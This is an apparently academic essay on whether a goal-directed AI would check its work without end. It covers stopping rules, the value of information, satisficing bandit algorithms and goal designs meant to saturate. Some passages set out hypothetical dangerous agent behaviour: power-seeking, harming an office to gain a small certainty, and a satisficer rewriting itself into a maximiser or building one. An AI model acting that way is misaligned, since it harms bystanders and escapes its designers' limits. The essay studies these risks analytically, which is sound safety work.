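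The copying agent could decide whether to continue by considering only whether the next check is worth making on its own. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, treats the problems in which this shortcut is optimal. In these problems, once the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either. The shortcut can fail for the agent that had to make exactly one million paperclips. After two reassuring counts, a third count alone was worth nothing, but a plan to alter the pile only after three bad counts raised the probability of success by 0.00001. The first extra count is nearly always reassuring and ends the plan, so the plan takes barely more than one count on average. If each count reduces the agent's payoff by a millionth of the goal's value, the plan's benefit is about ten times that loss, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would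 miss it.

This agent still stops soon afterwards. A third reassuring count reduces its doubt to about one in nine million. No plan can gain more than that, and the agent would lose more by making even one more count, so no plan of any length is worth starting.

### Checks that can do damage

An agent that cares only about its copy has no other use for the machine time, such as printing stamps, so premise 4 is true for this agent. It may still have a reason to stop checking. Suppose that the effort of checking doesn't matter to the agent, but that each check has a probability *r* of permanently ruining a complete copy, because reading wears out an old, irreplaceable disk. A check then raises the probability of success by 0.9 times the chance of an undiscovered fault, and lowers it by about *r*.

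If *r* is one in a million, the calculation gives the same result as before, and the agent stops after four checks. By then the chance of an undiscovered fault is about one in a million, and the chance that checking has ruined the disk is about four in a million. A fifth check would lower the first chance by 0.9 in a million and raise the second by one in a million. The agent is still uncertain, has unlimited time and wants only a complete copy, but further checking would make a complete copy less likely.

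Tarsney's agents likewise risk a bad outcome for the chance of a better position only if the risk is small enough. If the bad outcome scores 0 and the better position is certain success, the risk must be smaller than the agent's current doubt that it has succeeded. So the more certain an agent is that it has finished, the less risk it will take to become more certain. For example, an agent with a one-in-a-million doubt would refuse a perfect inspection that had a two-in-a-million chance of destroying the result.

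However, the risk of damage ends checking only if later checks can't repair that damage. Suppose that each check has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an ordinary fault, which the next check has the usual 90% chance of finding. The chance of failure is then about 2.1 in a million after four checks, 1.2 after five and 1.12 after six, and it keeps falling towards 1.11 without reaching it. A plan with one more check always does slightly better, so an agent that gives no weight to effort would go on checking, mostly for damage caused by its own earlier checks.

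### Why a little information may be worth nothing

An uncertain agent may also decline to gather information because the first small amount can have no marginal value. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that this holds under certain conditions, even for an agent that would gain from having a lot of information.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. Let θ be the amount of information, with 0 for none, and let *q*(*y* | *s*, θ) be the probability of signal *y* when the true state is *s*. Radner and Stiglitz assume that there are finitely many states and signals, and that the signal probabilities change smoothly as θ rises from 0. They also assume that the agent's best action changes continuously, starting from a single action *a*₀ that it would take without information. If everything is differentiable,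 the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is

$$V'(0)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a_0,s)\sum_y \frac{\partial q(y\mid s,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{\theta=0}=0$$

The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the signals add up to 1, so their increases and decreases cancel. The formula has no term for the agent's change of action because *a*₀ was already its best action, and a small change from the best action has no first-order effect.

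If information is useful at all under these conditions, its marginal value must rise over some range before it falls. Chade and Schlee note that an agent will then buy either a substantial amount or none. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, find that for an agent watching a noisy reading with an unknown trend, the marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. As the price of information rises, demand at some point drops abruptly to zero. Demand is also highest when the agent is most uncertain, whereas an agent that has almost certainly finished has little uncertainty left.

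Chade and Schlee later pointed out that the result can fail if the agent is initially indifferent between two actions, because even the slightest evidence may then decide the choice. It can also fail if a small amount of information brings a small chance of a decisive signal. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone under which the first small amount is worthless to every agent, whatever its preferences.

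De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, compare two kinds of evidence. The first is a continuous noisy reading, like the one Keppo and colleagues study. A brief look at it has no marginal value to a confident agent, meaning one whose best action would stay the same after a small change in belief. The second is occasional separate events, such as error messages. Watching briefly for these has marginal value even to a confident agent, if a single event would be enough to change its action.

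The copying agent in the first example was confident in this sense, since it gave failure a 1% chance and would copy again only if that chance rose above 2%. If incomplete copies produced error messages slightly more than twice as often as complete ones, a single message would raise the chance above 2%. Watching for messages would then be worth something from the first second.

The theorem of Radner and Stiglitz supports the reply less than one might expect, because it doesn't cover checks that expose faults, just as it doesn't cover error messages. The first check in the four-check example was worth 0.009, not zero. Where the theorem does apply, it concerns only a small amount of information, so an agent with no reason to glance at a gauge may still have a good reason to study it for a week.

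Rising returns also don't always give way quickly to falling ones. Chade and Schlee construct an example in which each further observation is worth more than the last. But if the agent's goal is bounded, this can't continue indefinitely, because the total gain can't exceed the agent's initial doubt.

### The hallucinated paperclips

If Bostrom's agent is hallucinating its paperclips perfectly, no recount can reveal it, because every observation is equally likely whether or not the agent is hallucinating. Any cost or risk, however small, is therefore a reason not to recount to settle this doubt.

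Imperfect hallucinations are harder to dismiss. In Heesen's model, an observation that is right 50.1% of the time is worth making, for a scientist at even odds, only if a wrong conclusion costs more than a thousand times as much as the observation. So a modest cost rules out very weak evidence. But Moscarini and Smith's result suggests the opposite when costs are very low. They merge any states that no signal can separate, which removes the perfect hallucination from the problem. As signals cost less, the two remaining states that are hardest to tell apart eventually determine how many signals the agent buys, whatever it believed at the start. An agent that has settled its ordinary doubts might then spend most of its effort on a far-fetched one that it can only just test.

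The numbers so far also depend on the checks' errors being independent. Suppose that, of the original 0.01 chance of failure, 0.0001 comes from a fault that comparing the two folders can't reveal, because the disk's software misreports what is on it. At a cost of one millionth per comparison, the agent still makes four comparisons, but the remaining chance of failure is about 0.0001, a hundred times higher than before. If the cost falls to a billionth, the agent makes three more comparisons, which reduce that chance by almost nothing.

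A different kind of check could be worth far more. If reading the disk on another machine finds 90% of the hidden faults, it adds 0.00009 to the agent's expected utility, which is ninety times the 0.000001 that a comparison uses up.

The number of new kinds of check the agent tries depends on how quickly their cost rises. Suppose each new kind finds 90% of what all the earlier kinds missed. If each costs one millionth, the agent uses two, worth ninety and nine millionths, and leaves the third, which would be worth only 0.9 millionths. If each costs ten times as much as the one before, because the easy ideas come first, the agent uses only one, since the second would cost ten millionths and be worth nine. Bostrom's agent will go on from counting to inspecting to ever more obscure doubts only if new kinds of check keep appearing and their cost falls about as fast as the doubt they address.

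### From helping a goal to being pursued

The endless-verification argument infers that the agent will run another check because the check would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the same inference in arguments about power. Bostrom has argued that some things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and distinguishes both from a third, that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which an argument for catastrophe also needs. More money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

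Thorstad doesn't discuss the demand for knowledge, but the distinction applies to it directly. In the four-check example, the agent stops at four even though a fifth check would make a complete copy more likely. The number of checks the agent makes depends on how much it gives up for each one, since the same doubt about the same copy led to four checks in one case and seven in the other.

The objection is weaker against the agent in the original argument. An expected-utility maximiser with one goal has no competing values, so it will make any helpful check that uses no resources and does no harm. Thorstad's case therefore depends on real agents having other values strong enough to restrain them. In support, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave moral reasons. One answer in a conversation is weak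 evidence of what an agent would do during a long task.

### If checking becomes almost free

Defenders of the original argument can answer that the costs and risks of checking depend on the agent's ability. A very capable agent might compare two folders in a microsecond, or learn to inspect a disk without wearing it out. Moscarini and Smith prove that the demand for signals grows without limit as their price falls to zero, so no fixed number of checks is enough for every agent.

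The number of checks grows very slowly as the cost falls, though. At a cost of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the goal's value, the copying agent in the four-check example would make 98 checks. It would be unlikely to fill the universe with computers to test its copy unless individual checks were enormous.

But the number of checks is a poor measure of the harm they might do, because a single check may do all the damage that anyone was worried about. The first check in that example was worth 0.009 of the goal's value to the agent. If that check required shutting down an office network for a day, the agent would do it as long as its own scoring penalized the shutdown by less than that, however much the shutdown harmed the people in the office.

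The risk that stops the agent from examining the copy further can also give it a reason to study safer ways of checking. When each check had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the disk, the agent could get its total risk of failure no lower than about five in a million. If it learned to make checks a thousand times safer, it could run seven of them and bring the total down to about eight in a billion. An agent that gives no weight to effort would want to learn how, even though this would raise its chance of success by only about five in a million.

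Capability may not remove every risk. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to be tempted by near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. An agent that has almost certainly met a satiable goal already has very good prospects. If it also shares the world with other powerful agents, an ambitious effort to remove a remaining one-in-a-million chance of failure could provoke them into interfering, and the chance of that could easily be greater than one in a million. An agent that nobody could oppose would not have this reason to hold back.

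The part of the reply that survives these objections is an upper bound on the average number of checks. Suppose that every check lowers the agent's utility by at least *c* and that its initial doubt *p* covers every way its goal could fail. If the agent stops immediately, its expected utility is at least 1 − *p*. A policy that makes *N* checks on average gives it at most 1 − *cN*, even if the checks remove all doubt. The agent will therefore never choose a policy for which *N* is greater than *p*/*c*.

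This limit holds whether or not errors are independent, and however many new kinds of check the agent invents. With a doubt of 0.01 and a cost of one millionth per check, the limit is 10,000 checks on average, compared with the four the agent made. An agent that gets a new task every year has a new limit for each task.

The bound requires a fixed minimum cost, *c*, which the agent's goal may not supply. If the agent also values machine time or the convenience of the people around it, *c* is above zero and checking ends. But *c* is zero if the agent values only its copy and its checks do no lasting damage, and the bound then puts no limit on checking.

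## The view that the decision rule sets how much an agent learns

An agent that values only its copy, and whose checks use up nothing and do no damage, keeps checking for as long as it maximises expected utility. A more modest goal wouldn't stop the checking, since the goal already concerns only one folder on one disk. Some writers therefore attribute the drive for more knowledge to maximising expected utility, and deny premise 1 of the endless-verification argument. On their view, an agent that is satisfied with probably having succeeded needs only a finite amount of evidence, even if gathering more has no downside.

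The simplest example is Arbital's satisficing broomstick, which needs an expected utility of only 0.95. It doesn't rank policies with 0.99 or 0.9999 above one with 0.95, so it has no series of ever better policies to work through. It can carry out an acceptable policy and then stop.

If a goal scores only 1 or 0, an agent that requires an expected utility of 0.95 tolerates a 5% chance of failure. This tolerated chance is the agent's sufficiency threshold, δ. The copying agent from the four-check example again makes four checks when δ is one in a million, and it makes seven when δ is one in a billion. The maximiser stopped at these numbers only because each check lowered its utility, whereas the satisficer has no reason to go past them even if checking doesn't lower its utility.

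But the rule doesn't forbid further checks either. Arbital points out that flooding the whole workshop would also meet the broomstick's threshold. By the same reasoning, the copying agent could settle on studying its disk for a century, or on building a second agent that maximises. Arbital warns that every part of the system has to be limited in the same way, and gives the example of a component that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. A component that improved the agent's picture of the world as far as possible would accumulate knowledge whatever the main goal required.

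Herbert Simon introduced satisficing to describe real organisms. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) recount in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* that Simon proposed in 1955 that models of choice should fit the information and computing capacity that people and animals have, and that a payoff might only have to clear a threshold. In 1956 he combined "satisfy" and "suffice" into one word and illustrated the idea with a mathematical model of foraging. The broader claim about artificial agents is that even one able to maximise would learn less if it satisficed.

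### What a search for the best option requires

Learning theorists can quantify this claim with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know and sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

Suppose the copying agent has to make a fresh copy every night and can use any of several copying programs. It doesn't know how reliable they are, but each morning it learns whether the last copy was complete, which scores 1, or incomplete, which scores 0. Every night it can use the program with the best record so far, or try another one and perhaps learn that it is better. Its regret is the total it loses by not using the best program every night. If μ\* is the best program's average payoff and μ(*t*) is the average payoff of the program it uses on night *t*, then over *T* nights

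$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-\mu(t)\big)$$

In 1985 the statisticians T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a learner seeking the best option can never entirely stop trying the others. If it is to do well whatever the payoffs turn out to be, the number of times *n* that it must try a given inferior option satisfies, for large *T*,

$$\mathbb{E}[n]\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log T}{D}$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two options' payoffs, which measures how quickly an agent can tell them apart from evidence. If the best program succeeds on 95% of nights and another on 75%, *D* is about 0.225. The agent must use the worse program about 61 times in a million nights and 92 times in a billion.

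The number of trials keeps growing because a mistake does more harm when more nights lie ahead. A program with a poor record may be the best one and have had a run of bad luck, and each further trial makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor. If the agent dismissed the best program by mistake, it would lose something every night from then on. With ten times as many nights ahead, it would lose ten times as much, so it needs to make the mistake ten times less likely, which takes a fixed number of extra trials.

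This exploration never ends, but it takes up only 61 nights in a million, or 0.006% of the agent's time. Bostrom's paperclip agent puts all its resources into checking because it loses nothing by doing so, whereas the nightly copier loses a fifth of a copy, on average, whenever it tries the worse program.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Reverdy and colleagues separate two ways a learner can demand less: satisfaction, which means accepting any option whose average payoff reaches a threshold, and sufficiency, which means accepting a chance of error below δ when judging that an option is satisfying. For example, an agent might accept any program that works on 85% of nights and need to be only 95% sure that it has one. It could also relax just one of these demands, by insisting on certainty about a modest program or by settling for 95% confidence that it has found the best one.

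They redefine regret to match. The learner's loss in a round is how far its option falls short of the threshold, or zero if the learner is already more than 1 − δ confident that the option is satisfying. The table gives their conclusions about how this loss grows over *T* rounds.

| What the learner wants | Certainty demanded (δ = 0) | Some error accepted (δ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | grows at least as fast as log *T* | can stay finite |
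| Any option above a known threshold | grows at least as fast as log *T* | can stay finite |

On this account, lowering the payoff threshold does not by itself end exploration. An agent that requires certainty never stops exploring, whether it seeks the best program or one with a modest payoff, because no finite amount of evidence brings certainty. If it accepts some error, the search is finite in both cases.

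δ does this by changing how their algorithms score options. Each option's score is its estimated payoff plus a multiple of the uncertainty in that estimate, and the best-seeking learner picks the option with the highest score. In the version that demands certainty, the multiple grows with time, from about 3.1 after a thousand rounds to 4.8 after a million, so a neglected option's score rises until the learner tries it again. In the version with δ at 0.05, the multiple stays at 1.96, so a neglected option's score doesn't rise and the learner can settle.

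Reverdy and colleagues simulated both versions 100 times on four options with average payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The regret of the learners that required certainty kept rising, while the regret of those with δ at 0.05 levelled off. Among the learners looking for the best option, the one that accepted a 5% chance of error switched between options about half as often as the one that required certainty, and earned almost as much.

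The price of extra confidence is low. To distinguish two options whose average payoffs differ by ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, a learner needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a difference of 0.1, the agent needs about 300 samples at δ = 0.05 and 1,400 at δ = one in a million, up to a constant factor. About 4.6 times as many samples therefore make it 50,000 times less likely to be wrong. Smaller differences take more samples to detect, since halving ε quadruples the number. As δ approaches zero, the number of samples grows without limit, which is another form of Cromwell's rule.

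### Finite search without a fixed error

The bottom-left cell of the table is wrong. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) showed in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that a learner with a known, attainable payoff threshold can keep its total shortfall finite without fixing any δ. They traced the mistake to a theorem that Reverdy and colleagues had borrowed. That theorem applies to a learner that picks several options at once and must identify all the best ones, whereas a satisficer needs only one good option.

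Their simplest algorithm tries every option once. After that, it picks the option with the highest average payoff so far if that average is at or above the threshold. Otherwise it picks at random.

A learner following this rule can choose an inadequate option for two reasons. One is that the option has had a lucky run. If its true average is Δ below the threshold, the chance that its record over *n* trials still reaches the threshold is at most exp(−*n*Δ²/2). Added up over every possible *n*, these chances come to no more than 2/Δ². The other reason is that no option's record reaches the threshold, so the learner is choosing at random. For that to happen, the best option must have had an unlucky run. If its true average is Δ\* above the threshold, the learner will pick it at random in this condition at most 2/Δ\*² times on average, and will pick the inadequate option equally often. With the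 initial trial, the expected number of times it ever picks a given inadequate option is therefore at most

$$1+\frac{2}{\Delta^2}+\frac{2}{(\Delta^*)^2}$$

If the nightly copier has a threshold of 85%, a good program that works on 95% of nights and a poor one that works on 75%, both gaps are 0.1 and the limit is 401 nights. *T* does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for a thousand nights and a trillion. (It is also a loose limit. The 61 nights in a million that the search for the best required would take about 10³⁹ nights to reach 401.)

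The agent never becomes certain that its program is good enough, but its doubt falls so fast that the mistakes it causes add up to a finite number. Reverdy and colleagues were right that a learner that had to be certain would never finish, but wrong to infer that a learner that only wants no shortfall must keep exploring. With δ at 0.05, their own definition stops counting a shortfall once the learner is confident enough, even if the learner is wrong. This is more lenient than the approach of Michel and colleagues, who count every shortfall for as long as it lasts.

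They also compared the two approaches in simulations with twenty options, four of which met the threshold. The total shortfall of Reverdy and colleagues' algorithm for a modest threshold kept growing, because that algorithm may pick any option whose *optimistic* score reaches the threshold, and the optimistic scores of neglected options rise with time. The total shortfall of SAT-UCB, a fuller version of the simple algorithm, levelled off. So the endless exploration came from Reverdy and colleagues' algorithm, and the problem did not require it.

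The correction also complicates the claim that maximising is to blame. Michel and colleagues adapted their method from a 2013 result by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues about learners that want the best option and know a payoff level that separates it from the others. The regret of these learners stays finite even though they maximise. Later work showed that knowing the best option's average payoff is enough to keep regret finite. Lai and Robbins's learner explores forever because it doesn't know how good the best option is, and so can never rule out that a neglected one is better. A learner that knows what payoff to look for can recognise an option that provides it, whether it wants the best option or an adequate one. Knowing the highest possible score isn't enough for this. A complete copy scores 1, but perhaps no program makes a complete copy every night, and the agent would need to know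 that the best one does so on, say, 95% of nights.

### SELECT

SAT-UCB works when there are only a few options. A shop setting a price has a continuous range of them, and some prices may fall short of the target by almost nothing. To detect a shortfall of 0.001 takes on the order of a million observations, and the shop can't do that for every price. *SELECT*, an algorithm that Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, designed for such cases, proceeds in rounds, each longer than the last:

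1. The learner runs an ordinary best-seeking algorithm for a while and then draws one of the options it used, at random, as a candidate. The longer the run, the closer the candidate is likely to be to the best option.
2. It uses the candidate a set number of times, to build up enough data for a fair test.
3. It keeps using the candidate and, after each payoff, recalculates a cautious estimate of the candidate's average. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the learner drops the candidate and begins the next round.

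The cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound. After *n* observations with an average of *x*, it equals

$$x-\sqrt{\frac{4\log n}{n}}$$

In the standard case with finitely many options, the search in round *i* lasts 4ⁱ choices and the set number of uses is also 4ⁱ. Suppose the nightly copier's candidate has worked on 95% of nights in its trial, and the threshold is 85%. In the fifth round, the trial lasts 1,024 nights and the cautious estimate is 79%, so the agent drops a good program. In the sixth round, the trial lasts 4,096 nights and the estimate is 86%, so the agent keeps it.

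Feng and colleagues prove that once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a one-in-four chance of ever ending. Each extra round adds about twice as much expected shortfall as the one before but is at most a quarter as likely to happen, so the total stays finite. An inadequate candidate that reaches the third step is used only about once more on average, however narrowly it misses the threshold.

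The agent can keep testing a program that has already passed without making extra observations, because it uses the program every night and hears every morning whether it worked. Its knowledge of the program grows for as long as it makes copies, but it neither seeks that knowledge nor gives up anything to get it.

If the agent tested once and then committed for good, it would do much worse, because any finite test can go wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has committed to the program that works on 75% of nights, which is 0.1 below the threshold. The expected shortfall is then 0.001 copies a night, or 1,000 copies over a million nights, and it grows in proportion to the number of nights. The agent could reduce the chance of error for longer jobs, but the number of tests would then grow with log *T*, so the search would no longer be finite. Both Michel and colleagues and Feng and colleagues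 reject this approach on these grounds.

The objection to committing applies only if the agent faces the choice repeatedly. An agent that has to make a single copy loses at most 0.01 by leaving a 1% doubt unresolved, because the doubt can cause only one failure. Arbital's broomstick has such a task and can carry out an acceptable policy without ever checking the cauldron. If it sees that the cauldron is half empty, whether it acts depends on whether its designer meant the 0.95 to apply once, when the broomstick chooses a policy, or again after every observation.

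SELECT's guarantee applies to its average total shortfall over many runs, so a few runs can still go very badly. Feng and colleagues found that this happens with SELECT and designed a variant, SELECT-LITE, that makes large total shortfalls much rarer and raises the average by only a constant. They also tested SELECT on a pricing problem based on real avocado sales, where its total shortfall levelled off and was lower than that of every algorithm they compared it with.

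### When nothing is good enough

All of these finite results assume that some option meets the threshold. If the nightly copier demands a program that works on 99% of nights and the best works on 95%, every program it chooses will fall short, however much it learns.

When no option meets the threshold, SAT-UCB and SELECT both go back to looking for the best one. SAT-UCB does so once even its optimistic estimate of every option is below the threshold, and its regret then grows with log *T*, as a maximiser's does. SELECT keeps rejecting candidates and starting longer searches. Feng and colleagues show that its ordinary regret, measured against the best option, grows at nearly the same rate as that of its search algorithm. This is a sensible way to limit the loss, but it means that a satisficer whose standard is too high never stops exploring.

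SELECT's total shortfall can also be larger when the threshold is only just within reach. With finitely many options, the upper bound on that shortfall roughly doubles each time the margin between the best option and the threshold halves.

The same problem can affect an agent with a single task. If δ is one in a million, no number of folder comparisons will be enough for the copying agent that had a 0.0001 chance of a hidden fault. If no evidence could settle the doubt, as with a perfect hallucination, no policy is acceptable, and Arbital's rule doesn't specify what the agent should do. Telling the agent to do the best it can in that case would turn it back into a maximiser. So δ has to be larger than the doubt that no evidence can remove, which the designer may find hard to estimate.

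Reverdy and colleagues let the user choose the payoff threshold. A learner might instead lower its own threshold after a long failure, or raise it after an easy success. Michel and colleagues suggest future research on adaptive thresholds, but expect that such a learner could not always keep its regret finite.

### Choosing what is worth learning

A threshold defines when an option is good enough, but not what the agent should learn while looking for one. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent decide this itself, using rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compressing a message while losing only a tolerable amount of detail. The agent treats its environment as the message and looks for the least information about it that would let the agent act well enough.

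Suppose that a copying program has a dial with 1,024 settings, that any of them is equally likely to be the best, and that settings near the best are nearly as good. To find the exact setting the agent needs 10 bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities. To find which eighth of the dial contains it, the agent needs only 3 bits. Arumugam and Van Roy call whatever the agent aims to find out its learning target, and score each possible target *A* by

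$$\text{loss}(A)=\text{bits needed to learn }A+\beta\times\text{average squared shortfall in payoff from acting on }A$$

The agent picks the target with the lowest loss. The designer sets β, which determines how many bits a given improvement in payoff is worth. Suppose the exact setting leaves no shortfall, the correct eighth of the dial leaves an average squared shortfall of 0.01, and a random setting, which requires no information, leaves 0.1. The losses are 10, 3 + 0.01β and 0.1β, respectively. Among these three targets, the agent learns nothing if β is below about 33, finds the correct eighth if β is between 33 and 700, and looks for the exact setting only if β is above 700.

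In the BLASTS algorithm, the agent recalculates its target in every round as its beliefs change. It draws a sample of ways the world might be, given what it has seen, and computes the best target for that sample. It then chooses each action with the probability that the action is the target.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that, with this method, the information the agent gathers about its successive targets over any number of rounds cannot on average exceed the loss of any one target at the start. With β at 100, the loss of the correct eighth of the dial is 3 + 1 = 4. The agent will therefore gather on average at most 4 bits about its targets, however long it runs, compared with the 10 it would need to find the exact setting. It may also learn other facts by accident, which the limit doesn't cover.

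The reduction in learning is greatest when the full truth is very complicated. If the dial turned smoothly instead of clicking between settings, its exact best position would be a real number, and no finite number of bits would identify it. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, call the general problem the curse of curiosity. Their example is learning to play the best possible Go on a mobile phone's hardware, where a designer might accept much weaker play to make the learning problem easier.

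In experiments with up to 250 options, BLASTS behaved almost randomly when β was very low and like a standard best-seeking method when β was very high. At some values in between, it settled on the best option in fewer rounds than the standard method. An agent that aims for less information can sometimes reach the best result sooner because it spends less time on distinctions that don't affect its choice.

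Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) extend the approach in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to agents that use neural networks and act over many steps. They describe an agent shopping on the internet, which would have to go through hundreds or thousands of offers to be sure of the best deal and might do better to settle for a good one. The designer no longer has to specify what the agent should learn, but must still decide how much a bit of information is worth by choosing β, which has to suit the particular problem and which they have no general way of setting.

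The agent in this method minimises a combined loss as thoroughly as it can, so it isn't a satisficer in Arbital's sense. It stops learning because the loss penalises bits of information, much as the maximiser stopped checking when each check lowered its utility. Here, though, the designer can impose the penalty even when the agent's goal gives no weight to time or effort. An agent can therefore optimise and still seek only a finite amount of knowledge, provided its objective penalises knowledge.

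### Changing conditions and longer tasks

The finite results for bandits also depend on each option's average payoff staying the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, study average payoffs that change at unknown times and stay constant in between. Even if some option is good enough at every moment, a single change can make the total shortfall grow with log *T* again. With more changes, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of stable periods times log *T*.

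The learner faces a trade-off between false alarms and slow reactions. If the nightly copier abandons its program after every short run of failures, it will often abandon a program that is still good. To keep false alarms rare over *T* nights, it has to wait for a run so bad that chance would produce it only about once in *T* nights. It then needs on the order of log *T* nights to notice that its program has deteriorated. If it knew when changes would happen, it could start again each time, and its shortfall would depend only on the number of changes. Zhang and colleagues also find that its total shortfall stays finite despite changes if some option is good enough throughout and no good option ever becomes inadequate.

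An agent that has to keep a copy safe until Friday cannot count on such conditions, because a working disk can fail before then.

Learning may also use up a limited resource, such as money or computing time. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, adapt SELECT to learners with fixed budgets. A learner could find an acceptable policy but run out of resources early through bad luck and fall short in every remaining round. Their algorithm therefore holds some of the budget in reserve and tests how much a candidate policy consumes as well as how well it performs. The total shortfall again stays finite if an acceptable policy exists and the budget is large enough relative to the length of the job.

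Most real tasks are also harder than a bandit because an action affects which situation the agent faces next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which a policy gives an action for every situation. Applying SAT-UCB with each policy as a separate option quickly becomes impractical, an obstacle Michel and colleagues noted in 2023. Twenty situations with three actions in each give about 3.5 billion policies. Hossein Hajiabolhassan and Ronald Ortner, two members of that team, have since analysed a learner seeking a policy whose long-run average payoff exceeds a threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pair also found that the total shortfall can stay finite if some policy exceeds the threshold. Feng and colleagues describe the result as applying to processes with a finite number of situations.

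Even in these longer tasks, the learner observes its payoffs. The nightly copier is told every morning whether the last copy was complete, but nobody tells Bostrom's agent whether it has made exactly a million paperclips. If the morning reports came from faulty software that marked every copy complete, each of these algorithms would settle on a program with a perfect record, and further reports would never reveal the mistake. The finite bounds limit how much an agent must learn from feedback it can trust on average, but they don't show how much it would take to establish that the feedback is trustworthy.

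The learners also choose from a fixed menu of prices, dial settings or copying programs. They can't rewrite the threshold, replace the decision rule or build another agent with a different rule. A more capable agent might be able to do all of these, and no bound on regret rules them out.

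## Designs meant to make a goal saturate

A goal or decision rule saturates if, past some point, it gives an agent no reason for further effort or learning. Satisficing does this, but it doesn't require the agent to stop. An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents could therefore start an unlimited search for evidence without breaking the rule. Researchers have proposed several designs to prevent this.

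### How a satisficer can become a maximiser

Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* compares two agents that might pursue the same goal. If *U* is the goal's utility function, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a maximiser of }U\text{ exists}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a satisficer of }U\text{ exists}]$$

because the maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected *U*, while the satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.) So if a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. When the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers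 manage to ban every version of this move.

The inequality shows that a satisficer is allowed to become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's. One reader objected that a satisficer with high enough expected utility would be content to stay as it was. Another reader gave an example in which staying a satisficer falls short of the target. Sally the satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, but can have 10 if she turns the 9 down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, and so would expect 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser. She could avoid this by committing to a whole policy before the toss, including refusing the 9, but then she would behave exactly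 as a maximiser does on this show.

In LessWrong's entry on mild optimisation, Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of deciding and would build another satisficer, but it may just as readily build a maximiser. Sally's case suggests that even the consistency can fail. Problems can also arise without a complete rewrite of the agent, because at many points in its reasoning it can take the best option as easily as an adequate one.

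### Aiming at a range

Armstrong next proposed a doubly bounded satisficer, which aims to keep its expected utility between a floor and a ceiling. It can't simply become a maximiser, because a maximiser might push expected utility above the ceiling. In 2017, *Agents that don't become maximisers* generalised this to any agent that maximises *f*(E(*U*)), where *f* neither always increases nor always decreases.

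Suppose the copying agent's target range for the probability that its copy is complete is 0.94 to 0.96. The probability is now 0.90, and a check that uses no resources would find and repair any fault. If the agent never checks, the probability stays too low at 0.90, and if it always checks, the probability rises too high, to 1. It can reach 0.95 by tossing a coin and checking only on heads. An agent that was already 99% sure of its copy would have to lower that probability, for example by giving itself a 4% chance of deleting the copy.

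Bostrom's range was for the number of paperclips, and an agent can always try to become surer of that number. Expected utility depends on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent is not similarly unsure of it. A reader asked Armstrong what would stop such an AI from acquiring unlimited intelligence and resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that a policy with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.9 for certain. Any doubt about sensors or calculations just lowers the figure to, say, 0.89, which is still within a range of 0.8 to 1.

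So the endless-verification argument doesn't apply to this agent, but the agent could still choose to verify endlessly. It might use the coin toss to choose between leaving the copy alone and building a data centre to inspect it. Armstrong concedes that the agent can mix an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency, and that in this respect it is no better than a satisficer.

A range can also give the agent a reason to avoid knowledge. Good's theorem covers expected-utility maximisers, and this agent isn't one. In Armstrong's example, an agent wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would show whether the claim is true, so the agent does better not to watch it. If its belief is 0.3, it might ask an unreliable person to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, hoping the account moves its belief into the range. It can't guarantee this, because its possible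 later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.3. At best, the account could raise its belief to 0.4 with probability 3/4 and lower it to 0 otherwise.

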